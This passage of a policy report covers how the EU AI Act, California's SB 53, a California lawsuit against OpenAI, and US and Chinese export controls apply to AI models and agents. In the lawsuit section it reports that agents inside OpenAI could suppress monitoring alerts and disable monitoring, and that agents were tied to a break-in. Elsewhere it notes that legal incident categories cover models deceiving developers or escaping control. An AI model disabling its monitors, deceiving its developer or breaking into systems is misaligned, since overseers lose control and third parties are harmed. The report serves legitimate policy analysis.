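If the company adapts the agent to rank job applicants, that use is high-risk. From December 2027, the company will need a risk management process, technical documentation, accuracy and security tests, automatic logs and a way for people to oversee the agent. Employers that use the agent will generally have to keep any logs they control for at least six months.

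The company will then need to know much more about the model. The Act requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing on the help they will give, but it exempts people who publish free and open-source tools. This exemption covers the harness's publishers but not the model's developer. Even so, a small company may struggle to get a written agreement from a developer in China that has never heard of the company.

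A customer who starts using the ordinary invoice agent to rank applicants without asking the seller becomes the provider and takes on these duties. Open harnesses make this change easier, so more users could become providers without realising it.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the threshold for the EU's presumption. They must publish a report on such a model's intended uses and restrictions before or when they release it. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using models internally.

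SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. A developer "deploys" a model by making it available for others to use, modify or copy, which includes publishing the weights. The framework has to cover how the developer protects unreleased weights against theft. The law doesn't require a developer to make a published model hard to tamper with or to monitor how people use it. It is mainly a disclosure law, and an open developer can make disclosures before release as well as a closed one can.

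Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The narrow definition of these incidents includes a loss of control that causes death or injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in at another company that injures nobody might not qualify. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

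An executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an order can't repeal a state law by itself.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes his two main arguments, both based on ideas much older than AI. Bonta alleges that OpenAI deceived the public with its promises about safety. He also argues that the company became a "public nuisance", a legal term for something that endangers the community at large, by developing dangerous models without the necessary safeguards. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

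Bonta relies partly on OpenAI's own publications. Boone reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The complaint also cites a later OpenAI study, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) quotes the state's view that poor security practices made the attack "entirely foreseeable".

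OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published since July and to its stronger safeguards. OpenAI has a point about fairness, but the fact that other companies have the same problem doesn't make its precautions adequate. More worryingly, companies may publish less if their own reports become evidence against them. A court could reduce that risk by giving credit for disclosure when deciding remedies.

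The case concerns agents that OpenAI ran itself, so the company had the transcripts, controlled the test environment and could change both. If a stranger had done the same with downloaded weights, the state would have had to show that publishing the model caused somebody else's attack. Deception would be easier to prove, because the developer of an open model can make false promises too. An order to change the company's practices would affect its next release but not the copies already in circulation.

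### The legal basis of the Fable 5 directive

No public account of the Commerce Department's June directive against Fable 5 names a statute. Greenberg Traurig calls the directive the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The department usually imposes such controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations.

The "deemed exports" rule in those regulations treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as exporting it to that person's country. This would explain why the directive covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Greenberg Traurig warns that the rule could also affect a company whose internal tools send foreign employees' requests to a controlled model without anyone noticing.

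It is less clear what Anthropic exported to its customers, who sent text to Fable 5 and got text back but never received the weights. In older advisory opinions, the Commerce Department said that letting foreigners use software on a remote server isn't by itself an export of the software. The government may have had a response, but the controls ended after 18 days, which left little time for a court to examine it.

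Published weights are treated differently, because US export regulations generally don't apply to software and technology published without restrictions. A January 2025 rule made this explicit for AI by controlling the weights of the most powerful closed models but not published ones. Four months later, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. This is awkward for a government worried about misuse, because export law is easiest to use against a closed service, whose vendor can monitor customers and add safeguards, and hardest to use against a model that has neither protection.

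### China's draft controls on 23 AI technologies

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) proposed adding 40 technologies to its list of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The ministry took comments until 15 November.

Under the proposal, installing a restricted model on servers abroad is an export and needs a licence, but letting foreigners use it through an API, a website or an app is not an export. 第一财经's *商务部：对于纳入限制类的人工智能技术开展海外本地化部署 属于技术出口管理范围* (2026) reports the Ministry of Commerce's explanation that the distinction depends on whether restricted technology moves out of China. A developer that uses its own cloud servers abroad could get an automatic licence, and lightweight versions that run on users' devices fall outside the controls.

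Technology that is already public, through open-source publication or academic papers, is exempt. For new open-source releases, the ministry promises automatic licences, approved almost as soon as the application is filed, according to 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The Tallinn company could therefore keep using the model it had downloaded, but its access to the next version would depend on a licence that the government expects to grant and could presumably refuse.

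How the rules will treat hacking is harder to predict. The draft would ban exports of technology for AI-driven generation of malicious code and restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. A model that can do both, such as GLM-5.3, might qualify for an automatic licence as an open-source release, or it might contain technology whose export is banned. Officials will have to specify in the final list which rule prevails if they want developers to know before they publish.

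According to *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a post by 玉渊谭天, an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, the draft would also ban exports of models trained on the country's "core data". It would restrict agents above a certain level of performance and ban exports of those meant mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or government. The post lists numerical markers such as 10²⁶ training operations, 2 trillion parameters or a place among the world's ten most capable models.

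Exporters already have to register before transferring any listed technology, including exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October. According to the same post, by 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open releases and overseas licensing. This suggests registration needn't cause much delay, although the account has an interest in reassuring foreign readers and mentions only two companies. Registration also gives the government a chance to object before a release that nobody could reverse.

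### Proposals for closing the gaps

One proposal is to give hosts legal duties, such as verifying customers, keeping records and installing safety fixes. Only a host can repair an open model for many customers at once. But hosts don't fit neatly into current EU law. The AI Act defines a "distributor" in terms of systems, not models, so a company that rents out access to someone else's model may not fit any of the Act's roles. Like technical checks by hosts, these duties would also mainly affect the people who are easiest to find, and honest customers would lose privacy and pay more. Host duties are still worth having for agents hosted by third parties, but they can't be expected to control self-hosted agents.

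Governments could instead regulate anyone who runs agents on a very large scale, with the same rules for open and closed systems. A company with ten thousand agents can afford staff to monitor them. But this approach would miss the worst cases if a few agents can break into a hospital's computers as easily as a few thousand can.

A third approach would make developers pay for foreseeable misuse of the models they publish. At present, victims and taxpayers bear much of that cost. Liability would give developers a strong reason to test carefully, but they can't monitor how published weights are used, so they can't price the risk or reduce it after release. Developers within reach of the courts might stop publishing while competitors elsewhere carried on, which would leave victims with nobody to sue. It would be fairer to hold developers liable for careless testing before release than for everything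 that happens afterwards.

The EU also needs to revisit its one-third rule for modifiers. It could treat anyone who deliberately removes a model's safeguards and distributes the result as its provider, however little computing power they used. Safety researchers do this to learn what a model could do, so they would need an exception, but malicious people would then claim to be researchers. Many uploaders are anonymous, so model hubs would have to do most of the enforcement.

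Cooperation is a milder option. Tse and colleagues cite advice from the Chinese standards body TC260 that developers and open-source communities work together to disclose risks, define prohibited uses and clarify each party's security duties. This would help people who want to use a model responsibly but would not constrain anyone else.

All of these proposals concern models that have left the company. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must also cover risky internal uses of advanced models, and the Hugging Face break-in is a good example of why. SB 53's summaries of internal risks are a start, but they depend on the company's own account. Inspectors with a legal right to see unreleased models and their logs could check that account. But the same right would give a government early access to the most powerful systems and leverage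 over the companies that build them. That is a serious objection after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and a reason for inspectors to be independent of the ministries that buy or restrict AI.
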